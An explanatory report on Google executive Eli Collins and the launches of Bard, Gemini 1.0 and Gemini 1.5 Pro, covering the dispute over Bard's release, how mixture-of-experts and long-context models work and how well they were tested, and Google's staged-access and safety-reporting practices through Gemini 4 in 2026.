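# Eli Collins and the launch of Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google's long-context model

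## Who is Eli Collins, and what did he say about Gemini?

Eli Collins is a Google executive who became vice president of product at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, in April 2023. The laboratory was then building Gemini, a family of AI models that Google hoped would help it catch up with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. On 15 February 2024 Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro and offered it first to a limited group of developers and business customers. Kahn (2024) reported in *Google unveils a more capable Gemini Pro AI* that the model could take in about 700,000 words of text or an hour of video in one request, more than any other model on the market. Collins had helped present the two launches that led up to this one, those of the chatbot Bard in March 2023 and Gemini 1.0 that December.

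Eli Collins was a vice president of research at Google when he and Sissie Hsiao, a vice president of product, signed the post announcing that Bard was open to the public (Hsiao and Collins (2023), in *Try Bard and share your feedback*). A month later, on 20 April 2023, Google merged its two main AI groups, DeepMind and the Brain team of Google Research, into one unit. In a staff note that Google DeepMind (2023) published that day, Demis Hassabis, the unit's chief executive, wrote that Collins would join his leadership team as vice president of product.

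By May 2025 his title was the shorter "VP, Google DeepMind", which he used in *Fuel your creativity with new generative media models and tools* (Collins, 2025), a post announcing the video generator Veo 3, the image generator Imagen 4 and the filmmaking tool Flow. His position since then is unclear. Hassabis stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive in August 2026 to become its chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

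### Language models and Gemini 1.0

Bard and Gemini both run on large language models, programs that learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and use them to produce more text. In their launch post, Hsiao and Collins likened such a model to a "prediction engine". When given a prompt, the model builds a reply one word at a time, selecting each from the words likely to come next. Always selecting the most likely word would make for dull answers, so the designers allow some variation.

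A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once. A token is a word or part of one, or, in models that handle other media, a piece of an image, a sound or a video. Kahn put a million tokens at roughly 700,000 words. A user asking about a long contract has to fit both the contract and the question inside the window.

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Hallucinations are hard to eliminate partly because models predict likely next words, and a likely word may not be true. Hsiao and Collins gave an example from Bard, their own product. When asked for easy indoor plants, Bard gave the ZZ plant's scientific name as *Zamioculcas zamioculcas* instead of *Zamioculcas zamiifolia*. The wrong name looks as scientific as the right one, so a reader who doesn't know botany would have no reason to doubt it.

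Google announced Gemini 1.0 on 6 December 2023 in *Introducing Gemini*, a post by Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023). The model came in three sizes. Nano was small enough to run on a phone. Pro, the middle size, went into Google's Bard chatbot the same day. Ultra, the largest, was due early in 2024. Gizmodo's *Meet Gemini, the AI That Google Says Is Way, Way Better* described Ultra as Google's competitor to GPT-4, OpenAI's best public model, and Pro as its answer to GPT-3.5, which ran the basic version of ChatGPT. Google stressed that Gemini was multimodal, meaning it could work with images, audio and video as well as text. In February 2024 Google renamed Bard as Gemini, so the name has since covered both the models and the chatbot.

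### The Bard launch post and the dispute over it

On 21 March 2023, Hsiao and Collins announced that people in the United States and the United Kingdom could sign up for Bard. They called it "an early experiment" and wrote that Google had learned a lot from its own testing and now needed feedback from more people. They also warned that language models pick up biases and stereotypes from their training data and can give "inaccurate, misleading or false information while presenting it confidently".

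They also said that Google was using human feedback and evaluation to improve the system, and that it capped the number of exchanges in a conversation to keep replies helpful and on topic. The other safeguards left the checking to users. Bard often offered several drafts of an answer, a "Google it" button led to search results, and a notice told users that Bard would not always get things right.

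In April, Bloomberg published a much more critical account of the launch, drawing on 18 current and former Google workers and on internal documents. Insurance Journal carries the text as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). Google had asked employees to try Bard shortly before the release, and one concluded that it was "a pathological liar". Another wrote that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and a tester who asked about scuba diving got answers likely to cause serious injury or death. Nearly 7,000 people viewed an internal message in February with a plea not to launch, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong on simple facts.

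The most serious allegation concerned Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that in March she overruled a risk evaluation in which members of her team had judged Bard unfit for release because of the harm it might do. The public launch followed soon after.

Bloomberg traced the hurry to December 2022, when Google's leaders declared a "code red" over the success of ChatGPT. That month Gennai told the group responsible for upholding the company's AI principles that some compromises might be necessary. Google scores products for readiness in several categories. A product still had to reach 100 percent on child safety, but she suggested that 80 or 85 percent might be enough on fairness, her term for reducing bias.

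Gennai replied that the decision to launch had not been hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and then referred the question to senior product, research and business leaders. She said they approved "a limited experimental launch" with further pre-training, stronger guardrails and suitable disclaimers. Brian Gabriel, a Google spokesperson, said the company was still investing in the teams that apply its AI principles. Bloomberg also found people inside Google who thought the checks were sufficient and Bard was safer than its competitors.

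In her reply, Gennai said who made the decision. She did not deny that her reviewers thought Bard was not ready, and she confirmed that the launch went ahead after they had given their assessment. The claim that the reviewers were overruled comes from unnamed sources, but the order of events does not depend on those sources.

Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders expected the public to forgive the shortcomings of new products as long as the company called them experiments. Hsiao and Collins used the word "experiment" prominently alongside a plain warning about false answers, as a candid company would also do. They did not mention the reviewers' objection, which an outsider could not have known about in March 2023. Bloomberg did not report that either of them took part in the decision to launch, and Gennai did not name the leaders who did.

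### The Gemini 1.0 launch

Nine months later, Collins was speaking to reporters as Google DeepMind's head of product. Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer, attended a briefing on 5 December 2023, the day before the launch, and asked Collins a question that day (*Google unveils Gemini*). Popular Science's *Google announces Gemini, its ‘multimodal’ answer to ChatGPT* dates his remark on safety to the launch event on 6 December. His other quoted remarks come from coverage of the same launch.

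Some of what Collins said about Gemini was ordinary salesmanship, such as telling reporters, "I am in awe of what it's capable of" (Liedtke and O'Brien (2023), *Google's Gemini AI launches to the public*, Associated Press). Gizmodo also quoted him as saying that Gemini, with a score of over 90 percent, was the first AI model to beat human experts on MMLU, a standard exam for language models that covers 57 subjects from mathematics to law. He added that it exceeded the best previous results on 30 of 32 widely used benchmarks.

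Those results were for Ultra, which the public could not yet use. Bard's users were getting Pro. Platformer gave Ultra's MMLU score as 90.0 percent, so any margin over 90 percent was very small. Popular Science compared the score with 86.4 percent for OpenAI's model and judged the improvements somewhat modest.

The technology publication The Information reported that Google had delayed Gemini because it "didn't reliably handle some non-English queries". When Gizmodo asked Collins about this, he said Gemini was "actually, quite performant with regards to multilingual capabilities". His answer did not really contradict the report, since a model can do well on average across languages and still fail in some of them. The upgraded Bard worked only in English at first, though Liedtke and O'Brien noted that Google executives expected no trouble adding other languages.

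Gizmodo also asked Collins whether Gemini's mathematical ability was a sign of progress toward artificial general intelligence, which the outlet defined as AI smarter than humans. The question came just after a Reuters report on a secret OpenAI model, Q*, that could supposedly solve basic mathematics problems. Collins said he had not seen the details of OpenAI's work and could not comment on it. He pointed to Google's progress in multimodal reasoning and advanced mathematics but did not address general intelligence.

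Newton had no more luck when he asked whether Gemini had shown any novel capabilities. By his account, Collins "basically told me, 'stay tuned,'" which is Newton's summary and may not be the exact wording. Newton then asked Hassabis, who was more forthcoming. Hassabis expected some new capabilities to emerge and told Platformer that finding them was part of the purpose of testing Ultra. When asked about future versions, he said his researchers were working on longer context windows, among other things. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with its million-token window, arrived ten weeks later. Nothing in Newton's account supports reading Collins's answer as a hint of it.

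Collins said that Gemini had undergone "the most comprehensive safety evaluations of any Google AI model". Popular Science mentioned one of the tests, a set of more than 100,000 problematic prompts from the Allen Institute for AI. The claim is weaker than it sounds because it compares Gemini only with Google's own earlier models, including the one behind Bard, which Google had released despite its reviewers' doubts. The evaluations were also unfinished for Ultra, the most powerful version. According to Platformer, Google was holding Ultra back to complete its trust and safety testing, and Hassabis described the model as "kind of in beta" in the meantime.

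Collins was most cautious about hallucination. In December, the week Google released Gemini to the public, he told reporters that the company had made "a ton of progress" on factuality and that Gemini was its best model in that respect, but he called hallucination "an unsolved research problem" (Liedtke and O'Brien). This went further than the Bard post in March, in which he and Hsiao admitted that language models get things wrong and promised that Bard would keep improving with feedback.

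### Who presented Gemini 1.5

Pichai and Hassabis, rather than Collins, announced the next model on 15 February 2024. In an opening note, Pichai said that developers and business customers would get a limited preview of what he called an experimental feature. Hassabis wrote the main text "on behalf of the Gemini team" (Hassabis, in *Our next-generation model*). He called the new model a step change in Google's approach and said that Gemini 1.5 Pro was the first version to go out for early testing.

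Oriol Vinyals, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind and one of the leaders of the Gemini project, explained it to the press. Vinyals has since left Google. ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up* reported that he joined Discovery Loop, a company that Google's former AI chief Jeff Dean founded with Sanjay Ghemawat to automate scientific experiments.

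On 15 February, Kahn and the Spanish news agency EFE each reported what Vinyals had told journalists. In EFE's report, which ran in El Venezolano Houston, he compared the million-token window with the context lengths of earlier work. He said that the mathematician Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was working with two words of context in the 1950s, and that a few hundred words had still been difficult only a few years before the launch. Vinyals also showed recorded demonstrations and said that the model worked in some ways much like the human brain. EFE's report included no evidence for that comparison.

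Neither account quotes Collins, and the launch coverage consulted contains no statement by him on Gemini 1.5. Vinyals did discuss hallucination, the subject on which Collins had been most candid. He told reporters that it remained a problem for AI in general, and that Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate was "no better or worse" than that of Google's earlier Gemini models. He gave no figure, so nobody outside the company could check the comparison. If it was accurate, the new model was no more reliable about facts than its predecessors, although it could process far more text at once.

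## How does Gemini 1.5 Pro take in a million tokens, and how well does it use them?

Google announced that Gemini 1.5 Pro had a mixture-of-experts design and a far longer context window. Mixture of experts reduces the computing needed for each token, but it does not by itself let a model read more tokens at once, and Google gave few details of how it lengthened the window. In Google's tests, the model was extremely good at finding one passage hidden in a long text, but it did much worse on harder tasks with texts of the same length.

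### Mixture of experts

Gemini 1.5 Pro is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each token separately. An ordinary layer has one feed-forward network for all tokens, while a mixture-of-experts layer has several, called experts, and sends each token through only a few.

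A small network called the router makes the selection, as Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, explain. It gives every expert a score for the token at hand. The layer runs only the experts with the highest scores, multiplies each one's output by a weight based on its score, and adds the results:

y = Σ gᵢ(x)Eᵢ(x)

Here x is the list of numbers for the token, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ(x) is that expert's weight. The sum covers only the selected experts.

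Google did not publish the number of experts in Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a layer has eight experts and runs two for each token. For the token "bank", the two highest scores are 2 for expert 3 and 1 for expert 6. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to one, here 0.73 and 0.27. Real outputs are long lists of numbers, but suppose expert 3 produces 4 and expert 6 produces 8. The layer's output is then 0.73 × 4 + 0.27 × 8, or about 5.1. The layer doesn't run the other six experts for this token. The next token may go to a different pair, and "bank" may also go to a different pair in the next layer.

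Mixtral, a model with published weights, has eight experts per layer and uses two of them for each token. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model has 47 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but uses only 13 billion of them for any one token. Mixtral still matched or beat Llama 2 70B, a conventional model with 70 billion parameters, on most benchmarks. Its design saves more computing than memory, because the machine has to hold all 47 billion parameters, any of which may be used for the next token.

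The router chooses experts for each token rather than for each question, according to Google's later technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025). A single question therefore passes through many experts, and none could answer it alone, since each is only a part of one layer. Descriptions at the launch were less precise. Kahn's launch report described Gemini 1.5 Pro as several smaller networks, "each specialized for a particular task", which suggests a legal model, a coding model and so on, with each question going to the right one. Google (2024) told developers that the model "routes your request" to a group of experts, and Vinyals told reporters that the active parameters depended on "the kind of queries", according to SiliconANGLE's *Google announces Gemini 1.5 for developers to experiment on* (2024).

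Experts specialize, but rarely by subject. Jiang and colleagues found that Mixtral's router sent biology abstracts, philosophy papers and scientific papers written in LaTeX, a typesetting language, to almost the same mix of experts. Form mattered more. For example, the router always sent indentation in code to the same experts. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) found experts with very narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX.

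Lasy and colleagues took the 20 features of text that best predicted when each expert would run and grouped them by meaning. An expert with a single subject would have all 20 in one group. On average, the features fell into about 11 groups, compared with roughly 17 expected by chance, so the experts had some coherence but each covered many unrelated things. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) reports some evidence of specialization by subject, identifying experts in which one subject had more than its usual share of specialized neurons. Gemini's experts may divide the work differently from those in the models that outsiders can inspect.

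### The cost of a long window

Attention is the expensive part of reading a long text. In its standard form it compares every token with every other, so doubling the length quadruples the work. Gemini 1.5 Pro's standard window was 128,000 tokens, which makes about 16 billion pairs in each layer. A million tokens makes a trillion:

(1,000,000 / 128,000)² ≈ 61

Going from Gemini 1.0's 32,000 tokens to a million increases attention's computation nearly a thousandfold, because it grows with the square of the number of tokens. Mixture of experts doesn't reduce this increase, because it changes the feed-forward networks, whose computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens. According to the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), attention can account for most of the computation needed to run a model even at 128,000 tokens.

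Long inputs also take a lot of memory, because a model stores intermediate results for every token in a cache as it reads. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) estimates that at a million tokens this cache usually takes up more memory than the model itself. The same paper describes a loss of accuracy as the text grows, because attention divides a fixed total among all the tokens and leaves a smaller share for any one useful token. The model can therefore miss a relevant sentence even when the whole text fits in the window.

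*When Does Content-Based Routing Work?* (2026) sorts the methods for avoiding this quadratic growth in computation into two groups. Some reduce the computation attention requires, for example by comparing only selected pairs of tokens or by approximating the result. Others replace attention with a recurrent mechanism, which carries information forward as it processes the text. Google did not disclose whether Gemini 1.5 Pro used any of these methods, so the factor of 61 applies to standard attention and is not a measurement of the computation Google used.

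### What Google disclosed about its method

Hassabis attributed the long window to "a series of machine learning innovations" without naming any. A day later, Google published Gartenberg's (2024) interviews with members of the team in a post titled *What is a long context window?* The team had originally aimed for 128,000 tokens, but Nikolay Savinov, a research lead, proposed a million. Denis Teplyashin, an engineer, described a series of breakthroughs that took the team from 128,000 tokens to 512,000, then to a million, and then to 10 million in internal research. Savinov said that 10 million was already close to the "thermal limit" of Tensor Processing Units, Google's own AI chips. Gartenberg also reported that the million-token window required a lot of computation and that the team was still working to reduce delays.

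Google's technical report disclosed little about how the model works. *The Gemini 1.5 Report*, an independent commentary on the May 2024 version, quotes the main details. Google called the model a sparse mixture-of-experts transformer and said it had trained it on "a wide variety of data", using groups of 4,096 chips in several data centers. The commentator was pleased that Google withheld the rest, and took it as a sign that the company had learned to protect its competitive advantages. The secrecy also means that outsiders can measure the model's performance but cannot tell which innovation was responsible for it. In *The AI detective*, a Google Cloud post, Wong (2024) listed mixture of experts among the reasons for the model's success at retrieval, but cited no experiment that isolated its effect.

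### Google's test results

On ordinary benchmarks, Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Gemini 1.0 Pro in 87 percent of cases and performed at about the level of 1.0 Ultra, according to Hassabis. Pichai added that it matched Ultra with less computing. This was a considerable advance for a mid-size model. However, the 87 percent figure counts wins without showing their margins, and Google used these benchmarks in developing its models. The commentator in *The Gemini 1.5 Report* suspected some selection in Google's tests but thought the company was being basically fair, since outsiders could easily run most of the standard ones.

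Google's main test of the long window was the "needle in a haystack". Testers put an unrelated sentence somewhere in a long text and ask the model to retrieve it, then repeat the test with different lengths and positions. Hassabis announced a success rate of 99 percent in blocks of up to a million tokens. Wong later reported more than 99.7 percent for text, video and audio. The rate was 99.2 percent at 10 million tokens of text, a length Google tested but did not offer to customers. The model also found a secret word shown in a single frame of a 10.5-hour video and a spoken keyword in up to 107 hours of audio.

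These are excellent scores on an easy test. An unrelated sentence stands out from the text around it, and the model only has to find and repeat it. In a harder version, Google hid 100 needles and asked for all of them at once. Wong reported 60 percent recall at a million tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo averaged about 50 percent at its own limit of 128,000 tokens. Elsewhere in her post, Wong gives 99.7 percent for the same harder test, which contradicts her 60 percent and is probably the single-needle result. The 60 percent figure is more relevant to a lawyer who wants every indemnity clause in a set of contracts.

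In a third test, the model had to reproduce a particular earlier reply from a long conversation. Wong reported 75 percent accuracy at a million tokens.

The GDELT Project, an outside tester that monitors world news, got less consistent results. It ran needle tests on real material and repeated them two weeks later. *Gemini 1.5 Pro's 1 Million Token Model*, the project's account of the tests, reports that performance had dropped sharply on exactly the same content. GDELT blamed changes to the model and to its guardrails, the filters that stop it from producing certain output. Reordering the prompt seemed to reduce false alarms from the filters. Google's scores are therefore a guide to the version it tested, which may not be the version a customer uses.

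### Translating Kalamang

Google tested the model on Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. In the test, called Machine Translation from One Book, the model received a grammar book, a word list and about 400 pairs of sentences in Kalamang and English. Hassabis wrote that it then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same material. The model seemed to have picked up the language the way a student does.

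In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested which parts of the book helped a model translate. They separated its example sentences and word pairs from its explanations of grammar and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model than Pro. They scored the translations with chrF++, which gives higher scores to translations whose characters and words more closely match a reference translation.

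| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Grammar explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Example sentences and word pairs only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The examples make up less than a fifth of the book, but translation into English was as good with them alone as with the whole book. Translation from English was somewhat worse with the examples alone, but adding word-by-word glosses to the example sentences raised the score to 33.7, closing most of the gap. Aycock and colleagues found no significant advantage from adding the explanations. *The Gemini 1.5 Report* similarly describes the second half of the grammar book as nearly useless in Google's own tests.

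Aycock and colleagues also criticized the original test. It had only 50 short, easy sentences in each translation direction, and the person who provided the human score could learn from the examples during the test. In Google's version, that person was not fluent in Kalamang but rated both the model's translations and their own.

Gemini still learned to translate from material in its prompt, but these findings undercut the comparison with a student who reads a grammar. They also weaken the case for the long window, since the example sentences, unlike the full book, fit easily within 128,000 tokens. The retest used Flash, so Pro may have made better use of the explanations.

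### The launch demonstrations

Vinyals showed reporters recordings of the model analyzing *Sherlock Jr.*, a silent Buster Keaton film of about 45 minutes. At one frame per second, the film came to 684,000 tokens, according to Wong. A user asked about a piece of paper taken from someone's pocket. After about a minute, SiliconANGLE reported, the model identified it as a pawn ticket and gave the date on it and the time of the scene. The model also found a scene when given a rough drawing of water pouring onto an actor. In another demonstration, it searched the 402-page transcripts of the Apollo 11 mission and found moments when the astronauts were joking.

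The recordings showed that the model could do these things, but they were poor evidence of how often it succeeded. When reporters asked, Vinyals implied that Google might have left out less successful attempts, according to Kahn. Reporters had reason to ask because in December many journalists and technologists had criticized Google for editing a Gemini video in a way that made the model look faster and more perceptive than it was.

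Vinyals also acknowledged that the model kept nothing between sessions, so a user who supplied a dictionary one month would have to supply it again the next. He admitted that it hallucinated about as often as its predecessors. This is compatible with its near-perfect needle scores, which measure whether the model can repeat a sentence that is in the text, not how often it makes things up.

### Finding a fact and reasoning over a long text

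Google's later results for Gemini 1.5 Pro are much weaker than those it published at launch. By 2025 Google was using harder tests, and *Gemini 2.5* compares an updated 1.5 Pro with its successor on two of them. LOFT measures difficult retrieval, and MRCR-V2, which Google classes as long-context reasoning, is a harder version of the conversation test with eight needles.

| Test | Length in tokens | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
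|---|---|---|---|
| LOFT | up to 128,000 | 75.9% | 87.0% |
| LOFT | 1 million | 47.1% | 69.8% |
| MRCR-V2 | up to 128,000 | 26.2% | 58.0% |
| MRCR-V2 | 1 million | 12.1% | 16.4% |

Both models lost accuracy at a million tokens on both tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept four-fifths of its score on retrieval but less than a third on MRCR-V2, where it lost most of its lead over 1.5 Pro. A larger model was not always better, since the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 21.0 percent on MRCR-V2 at that length, higher than 2.5 Pro. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 12.1 percent here, compared with the 75 percent Wong reported, because this test is harder, not because the model got worse.

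A more informal example comes from 2025, when Joel Zhang, a developer with no connection to Google, built a system that let Gemini 2.5 Pro play *Pokémon Blue*. The model finished the game in 813 hours, and then in 406.5 hours with a fixed setup. Some of its maze solutions required reasoning over more than 100,000 tokens. But when the history of play grew well beyond that length, the model tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans. Google called the observation anecdotal, and used it to distinguish between retrieving facts from a long context and using that context for multi-step reasoning.

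Google has since improved its models greatly, but their advertised context window has stayed about the same size. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached two million tokens later in 2024. Gemini 4 Argon, released in September 2026, has a one-million-token window, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)*. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Neon* lists the same figure for Neon, which followed in November. A user cannot fill all of Argon's window with documents, because the input, the model's reasoning and its answer share the space, as Yang (2026) reported for the Chinese site DoNews in *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个*.

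Argon scores 53 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, where the median for comparable models is 26. Only one of the index's ten tests concerns long texts, so the total cannot show whether Argon still has the weakness that Google measured in 2025.

Users of the Gemini app may not get the full window. In June 2026, Simons (2026) reported complaints from subscribers to Google's paid plans, which promise up to a million tokens, in *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to*. The subscribers said their chats lost track of earlier material long before reaching that limit. The complaints came from only a few people and concerned the app, which may handle long conversations differently from the model that developers use directly.

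## Who could use Gemini 1.5 Pro first, and why?

Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a limited release on 15 February 2024, which it called a private preview. Developers could sign up through AI Studio, Google's free web tool for building with its models. Business customers had to contact their account team for Vertex AI, Google Cloud's service for building AI products. Hassabis gave these terms in the launch post but did not say how many people Google would admit or how it would choose them.

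Early testers could use up to a million tokens for free during the test, instead of the standard 128,000. Hassabis planned to introduce price tiers later, starting at 128,000 tokens and rising to a million. Google (2024) told developers that the largest window in any publicly available language model had until then been 200,000 tokens, a fifth of what the testers could use.

Developers could upload several PDFs at once, a whole code repository or an hour of video. AI Studio turned the video into frames and left out the sound, although Google advertised that the model could take in 11 hours of audio. Developers got audio understanding in April, according to Google's *Gemini 1.5 Pro updates, 1.5 Flash debut and 2 new Gemma models*.

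### Google's reasons for a limited preview

Google gave mostly engineering reasons for going slowly. Hassabis warned testers to expect slower replies and wrote that his teams were working to reduce both the delay and the computing the model required. Long prompts take a lot of computing to process, so giving everyone a free million-token window would have been very expensive for Google. The company also told developers that it would continue to fine-tune the model and collect their feedback during a "phased rollout".

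Hassabis discussed safety under a separate heading and did not give it as a reason for limiting access. He wrote that Google had evaluated the model for content safety and for representational harms, such as demeaning stereotypes, and would expand this testing. He added that Google was still developing tests for the new long-context abilities. Outsiders therefore got the million-token window before Google had finished those tests. Keeping the preview small reduced the harm this could do, whether or not Google intended this.

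### From private to public preview

The private preview lasted 54 days, until Google put 1.5 Pro into public preview on Vertex AI on 9 April 2024 with a window of up to a million tokens. Vahdat (2024), Google's chief technologist for AI and infrastructure, said the release would bring the long window to "developers everywhere". The Decoder cautioned in *Google launches Imagen 2.0 with image animations* that models with such large windows still had significant weaknesses in handling the content users gave them.

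By 14 May the public preview also covered AI Studio. In *Gemini breaks new ground with a faster model, longer context, AI agents*, posted that day, Hassabis (2024) opened a waiting list for a two-million-token version. He also said Google was adding 1.5 Pro to Gemini Advanced, the paid version of its chatbot, and to its Workspace office software.

The same post introduced Gemini 1.5 Flash, which Google had trained by distillation, a method of transferring skills from a larger model to a smaller one. Hassabis wrote that user feedback had shown that some applications needed faster and cheaper replies. Google evidently learned this from early access and built Flash in response. Hassabis did not mention any safety problem that early users had found.

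He also gave no date for general availability, the stage after preview. Three months after the launch, any developer could use 1.5 Pro, but Google still called it a preview.

### Bard and Gemini Ultra

Google had also released its previous products in stages. Bard opened in March 2023 with a waiting list, which let Google control how many people used it. But anyone in the United States or the United Kingdom could apply, and Google did not favor applicants who were good at finding faults.

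Google gave safety as a reason for waiting to release Gemini Ultra, citing "extensive trust and safety checks" in *Learn more about Gemini, our most capable AI model* (2023). It planned to give Ultra first to selected customers, developers and partners, along with "safety and responsibility experts", according to Axios' *Google shows off Gemini, its latest bid to keep pace with OpenAI*.

Subscribers to Gemini Advanced got Ultra about nine weeks later, the week before Google announced 1.5 Pro. Hassabis wrote in the 1.5 announcement that his teams had used the time to make Ultra safer, but he did not describe any fault they had fixed. Pichai wrote on 15 February that developers and Cloud customers could begin building with Ultra that day, but Google's post for developers described a continuing rollout to "select developers and partners".

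### The argument over staged access

Releasing a model to a few people first limits the damage from a serious fault and gives the developer a chance to fix it before everyone else gets access. Outsiders also try things that a company's own testers don't think of. These are good reasons to start small, whether the problem is slow replies or dangerous ones.

However, finding a fault early only helps if the company acts on it. Google's employees had found dangerous answers in Bard before the public launch, and Google released it anyway as an experiment. A small test also reveals some faults much more easily than others. Developers who sign up to analyze long documents will notice within minutes that the model is slow, but they may never run into a harm that arises once in a million conversations.

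Another objection is that the labels "preview" and "experimental" suggest a limited test, but a company can give a preview to anyone it likes. If it also treats the label as a reason to delay its safety documents, people can use the model before they can read how the company tested it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a year later, is a much better example of this than Gemini 1.5 Pro, because Google published a technical report with the 1.5 Pro launch, while access was still limited.

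### The Gemini 2.5 Pro model card

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental free for anyone to use on 25 March 2025 without publishing anything about its safety testing, according to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. There was no model card, the summary of a model's abilities, limits and safety tests that developers usually publish. PauseAI says Google's head of product for Gemini told the news site TechCrunch on 3 April that this was because the company considered the model an "experimental" release. PauseAI does not name the official or connect the remark to Collins.

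Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in the Fortune article *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google appeared to have broken several promises. At the White House in July 2023, it had agreed to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than existing models. These reports were to cover safety evaluations, important limitations and adversarial test results. Google made similar commitments under a G7 code of conduct that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

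Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Fortune that nobody would accept a car or a plane whose maker rushed it to market and looked into safety later. A Google DeepMind spokesperson said that the company had tested the model before release and that a model card was "forthcoming".

The six-page card appeared on 16 April. By then Google was offering the model as a "preview", which PauseAI describes as essentially the same as the experimental version. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager" and complained that it lacked details of red teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave harmfully.

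Bankston thought the gaps suggested that Google had released the model before it finished testing, and that the testing was still incomplete. He said Google might instead have finished testing but adopted a policy of withholding results until it released a model to all its users (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate". It promised a fuller technical report once the final version was out, and said it would publish a more complete safety report "once per model family". Bankston worried that this would leave out versions adapted for work such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original model.

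The technical report, *Gemini 2.5*, bears the date 17 June 2025, twelve weeks after the public got the model.

Google's defense is stronger on the wording of its promises than on their purpose. The passages that Nolan and Kahn quote set no deadline, and Google eventually published the report. It may also have done all the testing it described, since its critics had no direct evidence otherwise. But a safety report is most useful to people who are deciding whether and how to use a model. The "experimental" label didn't limit who could use this one, and people had it for three weeks before the report came out.

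Google had a weaker case on outside testing. In Seoul it had promised to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders took part in assessing its models' risks. Nolan and Kahn asked whether the British or American government's AI safety institute had evaluated 2.5 Pro. Google did not answer, although it had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute. On 28 April it added to the model card that it had used "third party external testers", but PauseAI found that neither the card nor the later reports named them. This is hard to reconcile with Google's promise to explain who was involved, which applied even if no government took part.

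### Gemini 4 and the cyber defenders

In autumn 2026 Google went back to limited access with Gemini 4 Argon. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, announced on 30 September that the model was "rolling out soon" (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Schenck (2026), in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, reported that a very small group of testers working on cyber defense had access first, and that Google intended to admit others once it was satisfied that the model was robust. The testers came in through the Fairwind Program, a limited-access scheme run by Google DeepMind and Google Cloud, according to Kitson (2026), in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Argon, its new frontier model*.

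Fairwind admits Google Cloud customers, government agencies and security companies that Google trusts, according to Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. They use advanced Gemini models to find and fix flaws in their software. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* names hospitals and telecommunications companies among the defenders who should get a head start, since the same abilities are dangerous "in the wrong hands". Members are supposed to use the delay to repair their own systems before attackers can get the model too. This staged release has a different purpose from Gemini 1.5 Pro's, whose testers were helping Google improve the model.

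Google did the same with Gemini 4 Carbon. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced it on 28 October as the company's strongest model, and *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that vetted defenders in Fairwind got it first. Google had good reason to be careful, because without its guardrails the model could help an attacker. In that state, it scored 88.2 percent on a test of finding real vulnerabilities and 54.8 percent on a test of whether a flaw can be exploited, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026).

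The head start was short for both models. Google opened Argon more widely on 13 October and Carbon on 10 November. Kavukcuoglu announced Argon's wider release in a second post, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), and Carbon's in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026).

| Model | Announced | First outside users | Wider access | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 6 December 2023 | Selected customers, partners and safety experts | Early February 2024 | About nine weeks |
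| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15 February 2024 | Limited group of developers and businesses | 9 April 2024 | 54 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Anyone | 25 March 2025 | None |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 | Vetted cyber defenders | 13 October 2026 | 13 days |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October 2026 | Vetted cyber defenders | 10 November 2026 | 13 days |

In thirteen days, a defender may be able to use such a model to find many flaws, but a hospital or a telephone company probably couldn't repair them all, because large organizations have to test changes before installing them. The dates do not show how long Google tested either model before announcing it.

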